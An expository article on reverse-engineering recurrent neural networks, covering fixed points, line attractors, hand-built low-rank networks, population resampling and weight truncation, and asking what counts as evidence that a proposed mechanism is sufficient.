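# Low-rank and reduced recurrent networks as tests of whether a proposed mechanism is sufficient

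## What a fixed-point explanation claims and what a reduced model can test

A recurrent neural network is a network of simple units that feed back into one another, so its activity depends on both its past activity and the current input. This suits it to tasks that unfold in time, such as adding up evidence or reading a review word by word. Engineers use recurrent networks to process sequences. Neuroscientists train them on tasks borrowed from animal experiments and treat the trained network as a guess at how a brain circuit might do the same task. Training specifies what the network should output, but not how it should compute that output. A network of a thousand units has a million recurrent weights, and reading them one by one explains very little about how the network works.

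Researchers therefore look for a simpler mechanism inside the trained network, and the mechanism they propose often consists of fixed points, which are states that the dynamics leave unchanged while the input stays constant. One way to test the proposal is to build a reduced model, a smaller or more constrained system that has the proposed mechanism and little else, and see whether it can stand in for the original network. To judge such a test, we need to know what the explanation claims.

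### The network equation and its fixed points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, began this line of analysis with a network of $N$ units whose state is a vector $x$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + J\,\phi(x) + B\,u(t), \qquad z(t) = w^{\top}\phi(x(t)).$$

The function $\phi$, usually the S-shaped tanh, turns each unit's activation into a firing rate. The $N \times N$ matrix $J$ holds the recurrent weights, and $B$ carries the external input $u$ into the network. The term $-x$ makes each unit decay towards zero when nothing drives it. The equation on the right gives the output $z$ as a weighted sum of the firing rates, with one readout vector $w$ for each output. Machine-learning versions usually update in discrete steps, computing each new state from the last state and the current input, but the same analysis applies.

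The whole right-hand side of the first equation, written $F(x,u)$, gives the velocity of the state. A fixed point is a state $x^*$ at which $F(x^*,u)=0$ for some constant input $u$. If the input changes, the fixed points can move or vanish. Sussillo and Barak trained one network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each set by a constant input. Each input level produced its own fixed point, which did not exist without that input.

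A fixed point is stable if the state returns to it after a small push. A saddle attracts the state along most directions and repels it along a few, which makes it a natural switching point between two stable states. Stable points are easy to find: let the network run until it settles. Saddles do not turn up that way. Sussillo and Barak's solution was to minimize

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x,u)|^2,$$

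half the squared speed of the state, which is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. The search starts many times over from states that the network visits while doing its task. Sometimes it ends at a state where the speed is small but not zero. This is a slow point, and if the drift is negligible over the length of a trial, a slow point can serve the network as well as a fixed point would.

Their best-known example is a 1,000-unit network that stores three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by brief input pulses. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, which appeared to carry the state from one memory to another. The other two each had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

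The analyst chooses how slow a point must be to count as a slow point. *JEDI* (2026), a study of methods for inferring neural dynamics, used a speed tolerance of $10^{-15}$ for a task-trained network and $10^{-9}$ for recordings from motor cortex. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) lists this subjectivity as a weakness of the method. It need not invalidate the results, since one can vary the threshold and see whether the conclusions change.

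### Linearization, time constants and line attractors

Near a fixed point the dynamics are close to linear. For a small displacement $\delta x = x - x^*$,

$$\frac{d\,\delta x}{dt} \approx F'(x^*)\,\delta x,$$

where $F'(x^*)$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of the velocity with respect to the state. This linearization splits the motion into independent patterns, or modes, one for each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the matrix. A mode evolves as $e^{\lambda t}$. If the real part of $\lambda$ is negative, the mode decays with time constant $1/|\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda|$; if it is positive, the mode grows; if $\lambda$ is close to zero, the mode barely changes, and whatever the network has written into it stays there. An imaginary part adds oscillation.

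In discrete time, a mode persists when $|\lambda|$ is close to one, and its time constant is $|1/\log|\lambda||$ steps. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a time constant of about 100 steps, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) calculated these time constants for networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. In their main example, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few modes could carry information from the first sentence to the last.

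They found an approximate line attractor in these networks, which is a row of nearly stable fixed points. At each point, one eigenvalue corresponds to a mode that persists almost unchanged, and the rest correspond to modes that decay quickly. A state pushed off the row therefore returns to it, while a state pushed along the row stays where it lands, so position along the row can store a continuous quantity and successive pushes add up. In these networks, that quantity was the running sentiment of the review. A word like "delicious" moved the state one way, "mediocre" moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The roughly 500 approximate fixed points lay along a curve aligned with the readout weights, as expected if the network's classification depends on position along the line.

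The usual justification for linearizing around a fixed point is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that the nonlinear dynamics near the point are qualitatively the same as the linear ones, provided that no mode is exactly marginal. An ideal line attractor has a marginal mode by definition, so the theorem does not apply to it. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) acknowledge this gap in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* and report that it has not caused much trouble in practice. Linearizing around slow points is more contentious. Sussillo and Barak hold that it remains useful as long as the linear term outweighs both the leftover drift and the curvature, while Marraffa and colleagues deny that it is valid there at all.

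### The context-dependent decision task

Much of the evidence on reduced models comes from one task, which two macaque monkeys performed in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). The monkey watches a patch of dots that vary in colour and drift mostly one way. A cue tells it whether to judge the motion or the colour, and it answers by looking at one of two targets. The same display can require opposite answers under the two cues, so the monkey has to use one kind of evidence and ignore the other.

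The network receives the display as two streams of noisy numbers, one for motion and one for colour. The average of each stream, which can be positive or negative, is the evidence. Two further inputs give the context, with one on and the other off. At the end of the trial, the output should be +1 if the relevant stream favoured the first choice and −1 if it favoured the second. Some later studies require more than this. For example, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) required the network to report the running total of the relevant stream at every moment.

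Mante and colleagues trained a network on the task and searched for its fixed points with the sensory inputs off. They found two approximate line attractors, one for each context, and each line ended in two stable points, one for each choice. Relevant evidence moved the state along the line. Irrelevant evidence entered the network just as strongly and at first also pushed the state partly along the line, but the recurrent dynamics then reversed that movement. The direction that determines how much of an input's effect along the line remains is called the selection vector.

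### Why a list of fixed points is only a hypothesis

Sussillo and Barak presented their method as a way to explore the hypothesis that fixed points and the linear dynamics around them reveal how a network computes. Smith and colleagues add that the method is not guaranteed to succeed. This caution is warranted, because a network can have fixed points that it does not use to compute. The two odd points in the three-bit memory are a mild example, and Qian and Pehlevan produced a much clearer one. They first trained 40 networks in the ordinary way on the context-dependent task, and all of them developed the familiar line attractors. They then trained another network while penalizing activity that resembled the standard solution. It also learned the task, but its activity oscillated. A search still found fixed points, but they were unstable and the network did not directly use them to hold the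 total.

This result also weakens an argument based on agreement between networks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, observes that networks trained on the same task end up with very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points, and takes this as support for reading them as dynamical systems. That may be right, but Qian and Pehlevan's networks suggest that much of the agreement comes from ordinary training's bias toward simple solutions. Finding line attractors in forty networks therefore does not show that the task needs one.

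Fixed points can exist before a network is trained. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) applies fixed-point analysis to the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates an internal state over a series of ticks. Every fixed point was stable in both the trained model and an untrained one. The stability came with the architecture, so finding it is little evidence of what training added.

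Even when the fixed points matter, more than one mechanism can fit them. Marraffa and colleagues re-examined a 100-unit network trained on the context-dependent task, with the sensory input switched on as well as off. With the input on, they found two stable fixed points separated by an unstable one. In their account, the input shifts the boundary between two basins, and the state moves to the stable point of whichever basin it is in, rather than accumulating input along a line. They interpret the "line attractor" seen with the input off as a slow path towards a single stable point. A one-variable equation was enough to reproduce the network's decisions.

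Sussillo and Barak strengthened an input pulse to an intact network in small steps and saw the state pass closer and closer to a saddle before it moved to the next memory. This is good evidence that the saddle governs that transition, but other parts of the network were also active and might have contributed. A reduced model excludes those parts. If a model with only a line attractor and a readout still makes the right choices, nothing else was necessary for those choices. If it fails, the explanation is missing something.

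A reduced model can reproduce some of a network's behaviour but not all of it, so whether it passes depends on what the test includes. The networks in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) learned by reinforcement to keep track of a location. A small core of their connectivity generated the dominant pattern of activity, but the networks needed the rest of their connectivity to locate accurately and to be robust to unfamiliar inputs. A test that checked only for the dominant pattern would have made the core look like the whole mechanism.

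### Four claims, and which of them is sufficiency

A researcher who says that a mechanism "explains" a network may be making any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. The mechanism could do the task.
2. A working model built on the mechanism does the task.
3. The model's internal activity also matches that of the original network.
4. The original network depends on the same causal steps.

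An argument on paper can support the claim that a mechanism could do the task. For example, a mode that lasts 1,000 words can, in principle, retain information about the start of a 175-word review. Building the model tests whether the mechanism still works with noise, awkward inputs and a fixed readout. A model that does the task may still lack behavioural match, meaning agreement with the original's outputs, because two systems can both score well and make different mistakes.

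A stricter test is trajectory match, meaning agreement in internal activity over time. In *The geometry of cognition*, a review of neural population research, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) make it the central criterion for network models of the brain, which they say should reproduce the geometry and timescales of neural activity as well as behaviour. But a trajectory match only compares two sets of recordings, so finding out whether the original system depends on a causal step requires intervening in that system.

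In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) studied networks that copy a sequence a set number of times and then stop. He took the state at the end of one copy, shifted it to where it would be with one fewer copy remaining, and let the unchanged network continue. The network stopped one copy early, and the whole shortened output was correct for 94.4% of new sequences. This is direct evidence that the altered state controls the stopping time, but it does not isolate a separate counter, because the shift acted on the complete state.

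A mechanism is sufficient if it is enough to produce the behaviour. The first claim asserts sufficiency and the second demonstrates it. A trajectory match also shows that the mechanism is enough to generate the observed activity, but not that the original generates its activity that way. Whether the original depends on the mechanism is a separate question. The word "sufficient" is easily read as claiming more than it does. Mante and colleagues called their mechanism "sufficient to explain" how both monkeys select and add up motion evidence, and their network reproduced the main features of the recordings. This makes the mechanism a serious candidate for what the monkeys' brains do, but does not establish that their brains use it.

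Researchers can build a reduced model in four ways. They can construct it by hand, choosing the weights so that the network has the proposed fixed points. They can extract it from the trained weights, keeping the part that seems to produce the behavior. They can fit it to the original network's recorded activity. Or they can replace the original with a readout and linear dynamics around its fixed points.

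A reduced model's agreement with the original network is weaker evidence when the model was built to produce that agreement. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, fitted a heavily constrained network to the activity of an unconstrained one that had learned the context-dependent task. They optimized for the close fit in activity, but they never trained the constrained network on the task's outputs, and it still made the right choices when they attached the original readout. Linearized models also need to be tested running on their own. Smith and colleagues found that the standard version drifts far from the original network's trajectory over many steps, so for comparison they restarted it from the original's true state at every step. Accuracy under those conditions supports the local approximation but doesn't show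 that the linearized model can do the task by itself.

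## Building a low-rank network by hand from a proposed mechanism

To build a network by hand, a researcher has to turn a mechanism, such as "two stable states, one for each value of a bit", into a full set of recurrent weights. This is close to hopeless for a general network, because no single weight corresponds to a stable state. It is manageable if the weight matrix has low rank, meaning that the recurrent connections act through only a few directions. The researcher can then write down the equation governing the network's few internal variables.

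### From weights to latent variables

The simplest case is rank one. Take two vectors $m$ and $n$, each with one entry per unit, and set

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\, m\, n^{\top},$$

so that the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is $m_i n_j / N$. The recurrent input to the network is then

$$J\,\phi(x) = m \left( \frac{1}{N}\, n^{\top} \phi(x) \right).$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, the sum of all the firing rates weighted by the entries of $n$. This number multiplies $m$, so the recurrent input is always a multiple of $m$, whatever the firing rates are.

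Suppose that an external signal $u(t)$ also enters the network along an input vector $I$. The velocity of the state now has three parts: the decay term $-x$, a multiple of $m$ and a multiple of $I$. Any part of the state that points in some other direction feels only the decay, so it shrinks as $e^{-t}$ and falls below 1% of its initial size within five time constants. What remains is

$$x = \kappa\, m + v\, I.$$

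If $m$ and $I$ are orthogonal, and $m$ has squared length $N$, projecting the network equation onto each of them gives

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i\, \phi(\kappa\, m_i + v\, I_i), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -v + u(t).$$

The right-hand sides contain only $\kappa$, $v$ and the input, so the system is closed. The variable $v$ is a smoothed copy of the input, and the latent variable $\kappa$ accounts for the remaining dynamics. This reduces a thousand coupled equations to two. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* that the reduction is exact for a low-rank network of any finite size, whatever the entries of the vectors.

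For rank $R$, the weight matrix is a sum of $R$ such products, $J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r m^{(r)} n^{(r)\top}$, and the network has $R$ latent variables. Each obeys an equation of the same form, and they influence one another because they all appear together inside $\phi$. The network has about $2RN$ recurrent parameters instead of $N^2$, so a rank-one network of 1,000 units has about 2,000 instead of 1,000,000.

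### Overlaps and fixed points

The designer can now choose fixed points by choosing angles between vectors. Switch the input off and look at small $\kappa$, where $\tanh$ is nearly a straight line of slope one. The sum in the latent equation becomes $\rho\kappa$, where

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\, m^{\top} n$$

is the overlap between the two connectivity vectors, and the equation becomes $d\kappa/dt \approx (\rho - 1)\kappa$. If the overlap is below one, activity along $m$ dies out. If it is above one, the feedback outweighs the decay and $\kappa$ grows until the units saturate. From then on the feedback levels off while the decay term keeps rising, and the two balance at a stable state. Since $\tanh$ is symmetric, there is a second stable state with the opposite sign.

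The overlap is also the only non-zero eigenvalue of $J$. At rank $R$, the overlaps between every $m$ and every $n$ form an $R \times R$ matrix that has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the full weight matrix. For a rank-two network of 1,000 neurons, a designer can therefore work with a two-by-two matrix instead of a million weights.

In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) turned this geometry into a design method. Their networks add random connections to the low-rank part, so the latent equations describe the average behaviour of a large network instead of holding exactly for each individual network. The roles of the vectors stay the same. If $n$ overlaps with an input vector but not with $m$, the response along $m$ grows gradually with the input. If $n$ also overlaps strongly with $m$, the network has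 two stable states, and a large enough input along $n$ removes one of them and forces the network into the other.

The first construction performs a Go-Nogo task, in which the network must respond to stimulus A and stay silent for stimulus B. Each stimulus is a random input vector, $I^A$ or $I^B$, and the readout is a random vector $w$. The connectivity is set by hand, without training, to $m = w$ and $n = I^A$. Stimulus A produces activity along $I^A$, which overlaps with $n$, so the recurrent connections generate activity along $m$ and the readout responds. Stimulus B drives the units just as strongly, but it is orthogonal to $n$, so nothing reaches the output. Adding the input vector of a second Go stimulus to $n$ makes the network respond to that stimulus too.

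In a harder version of the task, the network must respond only if the average strength of a fluctuating stimulus exceeds a threshold. The response has to jump rather than increase gradually, so Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic gave $m$ and $n$ a shared component, making their overlap large enough to create two stable states. The network starts in the lower state, and a sufficiently strong stimulus moves it to the upper one. Bringing the overlap closer to its critical value makes the network average the stimulus over a longer time, but it also lowers the threshold. Because the overlap controls both, this rank-one design cannot set them independently.

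For a Go-Nogo version of the context-dependent decision task, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic built a rank-two network, with one pair of vectors for each kind of evidence. The contextual cue shifts the thresholds so that irrelevant evidence cannot trigger the jump in activity. The network also integrated evidence slowly, although they imposed no separate condition for this. Because the two contexts are symmetric, the network nearly has a continuous ring of fixed points, and activity moves slowly along what remains of the ring. The trained network of Mante and colleagues had two line attractors instead. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic rightly say of their design that "other solutions can certainly be found".

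### A one-bit memory

The smallest useful example is a network that stores one bit. Let every entry of $m$ be $+1$ or $-1$, in any pattern, and set $n = 2m$, which makes the overlap 2. Let $\phi$ be $\tanh$, and let the input enter along $m$ itself, so that it adds directly to $\kappa$. The latent equation is

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 2 m_i \tanh(\kappa\, m_i) + u.$$

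Because $\tanh(-\kappa) = -\tanh(\kappa)$, the product $m_i \tanh(\kappa m_i)$ equals $\tanh(\kappa)$ whether $m_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. All $N$ terms are the same, and

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + 2\tanh(\kappa) + u.$$

With no input, the state is at rest where $\kappa = 2\tanh(\kappa)$, which happens at $0$ and approximately $\pm 1.915$. The slope of $-\kappa + 2\tanh(\kappa)$ is $-1 + 2(1 - \tanh^2\kappa)$. At zero the slope is $+1$, so small disturbances grow. At $\pm 1.915$ it is about $-0.83$, so small disturbances decay with a time constant of about 1.2. The two outer states store the two values of the bit, and the unstable state at zero is the boundary between them. A readout with weights $m/N$ gives $\tanh(\kappa)$, which is about $+0.96$ for one value of the bit and $-0.96$ for the other.

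Suppose the bit is at $-1.915$ and a positive input pushes it toward the positive state. The recurrent dynamics oppose this push most strongly at $\kappa \approx -0.881$, where the slope of the right-hand side is zero and its value without input is $0.881 - 1.414 = -0.533$. If a steady input is weaker than 0.533, $\kappa$ stops before this point and returns to $-1.915$ when the input ends. A stronger steady input removes the lower stable state, and $\kappa$ rises to positive values. With $u = 1$, it settles near 2.99, then relaxes to 1.915 once the input ends.

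The input must be both strong enough and long enough to push $\kappa$ past zero. An input of 1 takes about 3.1 time constants to do this. If it stops sooner, $\kappa$ is still negative and falls back. This trade-off between strength and duration follows from the mechanism and was not a separate design choice. One could look for it in a trained network that is thought to store its bit in the same way.

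Giving the network three pairs of vectors, each with its own random pattern of $+1$ and $-1$, does not reproduce the three-bit memory that Sussillo and Barak trained if the overlap is 2. The three latent variables share the same units and saturate them together, so the eight states that should hold the three bits are all unstable, and the network moves towards a state in which one latent variable is large and the other two are zero. Beiran and colleagues analysed networks of this kind, which include the memory model that Hopfield proposed in 1982. They found six stable states, two along each $m$. The eight combined states became stable only at much larger overlaps, and the other six remained stable too.

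Giving each bit its own third of the units does work. Each $m^{(r)}$ is then zero outside its third, and setting $n^{(r)} = 6m^{(r)}$ compensates for the smaller number of contributing units. The bits no longer interact, each follows the one-bit equation, and all eight combinations are stable. Since each bit can also sit at its unstable point, the network has $3^3 = 27$ fixed points: 8 stable, 12 with one unstable direction, 6 with two and 1 with three. The trained network also had eight stable states, but the saddles between them were different, so the hand-built network does not reliably show how the trained one moves from one memory to another.

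### Weights that make no difference

Return to the one-bit network and add to $n$ any vector $q$ that is orthogonal to $m$. The recurrent term becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (2m_i + q_i)\tanh(\kappa\, m_i) = 2\tanh(\kappa) + \tanh(\kappa)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i m_i = 2\tanh(\kappa),$$

because the last sum is zero. The equation for $\kappa$ is the same as before, but the weights can be very different. If the entries of $q$ are $+10$ and $-10$, the new weights are four or six times as large as the old ones, and many have changed sign. The cosine similarity between the two weight matrices is about 0.2, where 1 would mean that they were identical up to scale. Comparing the two networks weight by weight would suggest that they had little in common.

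This cancellation is exact because the entries of $m$ are all $+1$ or $-1$, which makes the pattern of firing rates an exact multiple of $m$. With other entries, $\tanh$ distorts the pattern, which may then overlap slightly with $q$. For large networks whose entries follow a Gaussian distribution, however, Beiran and colleagues derived latent equations that depend on the mean of $n$ and its covariances with $m$ and the input vectors, but not on its variance. A method such as LINT, which infers low-rank weights from recorded activity, can therefore recover at most the part of the weights that affects that activity.

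This freedom has two limits. First, drawing $q$ at random instead of making it exactly orthogonal leaves a chance overlap. For 1,000 units and entries of size 10, this overlap is typically about 0.3, enough to shift the stable states noticeably. Second, the two networks are equivalent only while the state stays on the line through $m$. Pushing the state off the line in the direction of $q$ changes $\kappa$ in the network with the altered $n$ but not in the one with the original $n$, so an experimenter could distinguish the networks even though they behave identically in the task.

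### What several populations add

The failed three-bit memory shows that a design must specify how the vectors' entries are jointly distributed across units, as well as the rank. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) represents each unit as a point whose coordinates are its entries in $m$, in $n$ and in the input vectors, so the network becomes a cloud of points. If the cloud has no clusters, its mean and covariances may describe it well enough. If it has clusters, each one is a population in a statistical sense, which need not correspond to any anatomical group.

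Beiran and colleagues worked out what a single Gaussian cloud centred on zero can do. In a large network, the vector $\kappa$ of latent variables obeys

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + g(\kappa)\,\sigma\,\kappa,$$

where $\sigma$ is the $R \times R$ matrix of overlaps and $g$ is the gain, the average slope of $\phi$ across the units. The gain is 1 when the network is quiet and falls towards zero as the units saturate. One gain multiplies every overlap, and this is very restrictive. A fixed point lies along an eigenvector of $\sigma$, at the distance where the gain has fallen to $1/\lambda$, with $\lambda$ the eigenvalue. Along another eigenvector, with eigenvalue $\lambda'$, a small disturbance then grows at the rate $\lambda'/\lambda - 1$. If $\lambda'$ is the larger of the two, that rate is positive and the fixed point is unstable. Only the pair of fixed points with the largest eigenvalue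 survives this test.

A network with a single population of this kind has at most two stable fixed points, however high its rank. Raising the rank adds saddle points but no more stable fixed points that could serve as memories. Such a network can also oscillate if the leading eigenvalues are complex, and if two eigenvalues are exactly equal, the theory predicts a continuous ring of stable states. In a network of finite size, random irregularities break up the ring. A few true fixed points remain, usually two in the simulations of Beiran and colleagues, and the state drifts slowly towards them around the rest of the ring. Randomly drawn weights can therefore give a designer only an approximate continuous attractor.

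A second population relaxes the restriction, because each population has its own gain. In one rank-one example, the first population has an $m$–$n$ covariance of $-10$ and large entries in $m$, while the second has a covariance of $+4.5$ and small entries in $m$. Near $\kappa = 0$ both populations are active and the negative feedback dominates, so zero is stable. As $\kappa$ moves away from zero, the first population saturates and its gain falls. The second population's positive feedback then sustains a stable state on either side of zero, giving the single latent variable three stable states in total.

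A rank-$R$ network with enough populations can approximate any $R$-dimensional dynamics over a bounded region, as long as the target flow is bounded and piecewise continuous. Each unit contributes a term $n_i\,\phi(m_i\kappa + v I_i)/N$ to the latent equation, and a feedforward network with one hidden layer computes exactly this kind of sum. Here $m_i$ is the weight into a hidden unit, $n_i$ is proportional to the weight out of it, and a constant input along $I$ provides its threshold. By the universal approximation theorem, such sums can approximate essentially any function over a bounded region, provided that $\phi$ is not a polynomial. The constant input is essential because without it, the symmetry of $\tanh$ makes the flow at $-\kappa$ the negative of the flow at $\kappa$.

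The theorem gives neither the weights nor the number of populations. Beiran and colleagues choose the number of populations, pick the statistics of $m$ and of the input vector at random, and solve for the statistics of $n$ by linear regression, so that the flow matches the target on a grid of points. They tested this method on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable model of self-sustained oscillation, using a 30 by 30 grid. With 15 populations, the network oscillated with a somewhat inaccurate shape and frequency. With 35, the theoretical flow was much closer to the target, but the simulated networks did not necessarily improve. Each population had only 2,000 units, and the errors from drawing a finite number of units grew with the number of populations.

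Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, used the same correspondence but found the weights by gradient descent. They trained a two-layer feedforward network to reproduce the target flow and then rewired it as a recurrent one. They also added noise, but only along directions within the chosen subspace, because independent noise in each unit would keep pushing the state out of it. A network of 64 units reproduced a noisy Van der Pol oscillator. The chaotic Lorenz system took 512 units, and the Dadras system, another standard test case, took 1,024.

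### Drawing new networks from a trained one

Unlike a hand-built network, a trained network works without anyone having chosen its weights, and much of their detail may be irrelevant. Beiran's group tested this in a companion study (Dubreuil et al., 2022). For each of several neuroscience tasks, they trained ten networks at every rank from one to five and identified the smallest rank sufficient for the task. The context-dependent decision task needed only rank one. A delayed match-to-sample task, in which the network reports whether two stimuli separated by a pause belong to the same category, needed rank two.

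Next they treated the units of a trained network as a cloud of points, fitted one Gaussian or a mixture of several to it, and drew a new set of units from the fit. The new network has the same means and covariances as the old one, up to sampling error, but keeps nothing else about the old weights, including which unit had which weights and any fine adjustment of one unit to another. If the new network can still do the task, none of that lost detail was necessary for it. This procedure tests whether a description of the connectivity is sufficient, whereas the one-bit memory tests a mechanism.

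One Gaussian was enough for the simpler tasks. On the context-dependent and match-to-sample tasks, networks drawn from one Gaussian performed poorly, while networks drawn from two populations performed well. For match-to-sample, however, the fitted statistics did not work well enough, so the researchers trained them further before drawing the new networks. The result therefore shows that two populations can do the task, but it is weaker evidence that the fit captured what the trained network was doing. On the context-dependent task, extra rank did not make up for the missing population, even when the researchers retrained the single Gaussian to perform as well as possible.

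This is because the contextual cue, like any other input, can change the units' gain. In a network with one population centred on zero, the cue can push $\kappa$ up or down, or lower the gain of all the units, which weakens both streams of evidence, not one alone. With two populations, the cue can drive one of them into the flat part of $\tanh$, where its units barely respond to further input. Little of the evidence then reaches $\kappa$ through those units, while the other population still passes on its evidence.

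Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's rank-two network seems to contradict this, since it handled a context-dependent task with a single Gaussian population. This is probably because the tasks differ. Their network only had to report whether the relevant evidence exceeded a threshold, and a cue can raise or lower a threshold just by pushing $\kappa$ up or down. Reporting whether the evidence is positive or negative requires more than this shift. The minimum number of populations therefore depends on the exact version of the task and should not be quoted for "context-dependent decisions" in general.

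The number of populations can also vary between networks that learned the same task. One network that Dubreuil and colleagues trained on the context-dependent task, with different training settings, used three populations, plus a fourth group of units that took no part. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (Barbosa, Proville and colleagues, 2023) applied the resampling test to a rank-one network trained on a task that rats had performed, in which the relevant feature of a sound was either its pitch or its location. The network needed at least three populations. Two of them each passed on one feature in one context, and the third's gain did not change between contexts. The test could not show whether the rats had the same structure, but it suggested what to look for in recordings from their auditory cortex, where the researchers found a similar pair of populations.

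A failure of the test is harder to interpret than a success, because it shows that the fitted description left out something the network needed but doesn't show what. For example, in networks trained without a limit on rank, the weights that training adds can become correlated with the random initial weights. Resampling destroys that correlation, which can hurt performance even in tasks for which populations are irrelevant.

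### Existence is cheap

A hand-built network that does its task proves that the mechanism is sufficient for it. Trying to build the network can also show that a mechanism that seemed adequate is not, as happened with the naive three-bit memory.

An obvious objection is that success was guaranteed. If a rank-$R$ network can approximate almost any flow in $R$ variables, then one can build a network for almost any mechanism written as such a flow, and for the competing mechanisms too. The one-bit memory is an extreme example. Its equation holds for any number of units, including a single unit that excites itself, so the existence of such a network is no evidence about how a trained network of a thousand units stores a bit.

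This objection is correct as far as it goes, but it leaves open how small the network can be. Limits on size can exclude mechanisms, which the universal approximation theorem cannot do. No rank-one network with a constant input can sustain an oscillation, because $\kappa$ moves along a line and would have to pass through the same value in both directions, while the latent equation allows only one direction at each value. So if a rank-one network does a task, the task does not require an internally generated oscillation, even though Qian and Pehlevan found a network that used one. A single Gaussian population centred on zero cannot do a task that needs three stable states, whatever its rank.

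Rank and the number of populations both matter, because a designer can trade one for the other. A rank-one network with 35 populations has a single latent variable, but the flow along that variable can be as complicated as the designer likes, so it would be misleading to call the network simple because its rank is one. The rank a network needs also depends on how well it has to perform. In the location-tracking networks of *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, the five strongest components of the trained weights were enough to collect more than 75% of the rewards, but collecting more than 99% took at least 224.

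## Cutting a trained network's weights down to the part that does the task

Keeping only some directions of the trained weights and running the network again is a more direct test than building a network by hand. Choosing which directions to keep is the hard part.

### Keeping the largest singular values

The usual first attempt relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

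$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_N \ge 0.$$

The vectors $a_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the vectors $b_i$. Each piece works like a pair of connectivity vectors. It projects the activity onto $b_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $s_i$, and feeds it back along $a_i$. Truncation keeps the first $k$ pieces and deletes the others. No rank-$k$ matrix is closer to $J$ than the result, as measured by the sum of squared differences between weights.

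A small change in the weights can substantially change what the network does. At a state $x$, piece $i$ adds $s_i\, a_i\,(b_i^{\top}\phi(x))$ to the velocity. This contribution depends on the component of the firing rates $\phi(x)$ along $b_i$ as well as on the singular value $s_i$, so a piece with a small singular value can matter, and one with a large singular value adds nothing if the firing rates never have a component along its $b_i$.

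Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, showed how badly this can mislead. They trained networks of 100 units, with no limit on rank and no penalty on large weights, to do the context-dependent decision task or to produce sine waves. Fewer than ten dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variance in activity. Yet truncation had to keep 88 of the 100 pieces in their example network for the decision task, and 86 in the one for sine waves, to hold the squared error to four times the original network's. That is a generous standard, since it allows the typical error to double.

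The singular values of these networks changed little during training and depended strongly on the rank of their initial random weights. Ordering the pieces by singular value therefore reflects how the researchers initialized the network more than what it learned.

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a 256-unit network to add two numbers modulo 113. Truncating the recurrent weight matrix to 32 components and each of the other weight matrices to 12 left accuracy at 100%. Using only the discarded components reduced it to chance. Truncation probably worked well partly because training included weight decay, which shrinks weights that don't help with the task. The network also reads only three symbols, so small errors have little time to build up.

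The figure of 224 components for near-perfect performance in the location-tracking network also came from truncation, and it probably overstates the rank the network needs. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* reports another experiment that kept only the first 15 principal components of the activity at each step and held the others at their average. At the speeds it was trained on, the agent still collected more than 99% of the rewards. If the recurrent weights are the only route from one state to the next, this restriction has the same effect on the recurrent input as replacing $J$ with a matrix of rank 15 and adding a constant bias. At unfamiliar speeds the agent needed more than 35 components, so the network also uses directions beyond its few dominant ones.

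### Why one more direction can ruin the network

Performance did not improve steadily as Krause and colleagues added pieces back in order of singular value. In one decision network, they examined two of the eight kinds of trial, which had the same context but required opposite choices. The network closely followed the original network's path on both with 60 pieces, but with 61 it made the same choice on both and so got one wrong.

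Restoring the 61st piece is surprisingly harmful, given that it belongs to the original matrix. To find out why, Krause and colleagues started both reduced networks from the original's slow points, with no input or noise, and compared where the recurrent dynamics pushed them. The two flow fields differed substantially only in the region that the state crosses at the start of a trial, when it is still between the two choices. A small push there can send the state towards the wrong choice, and the later dynamics do not bring it back.

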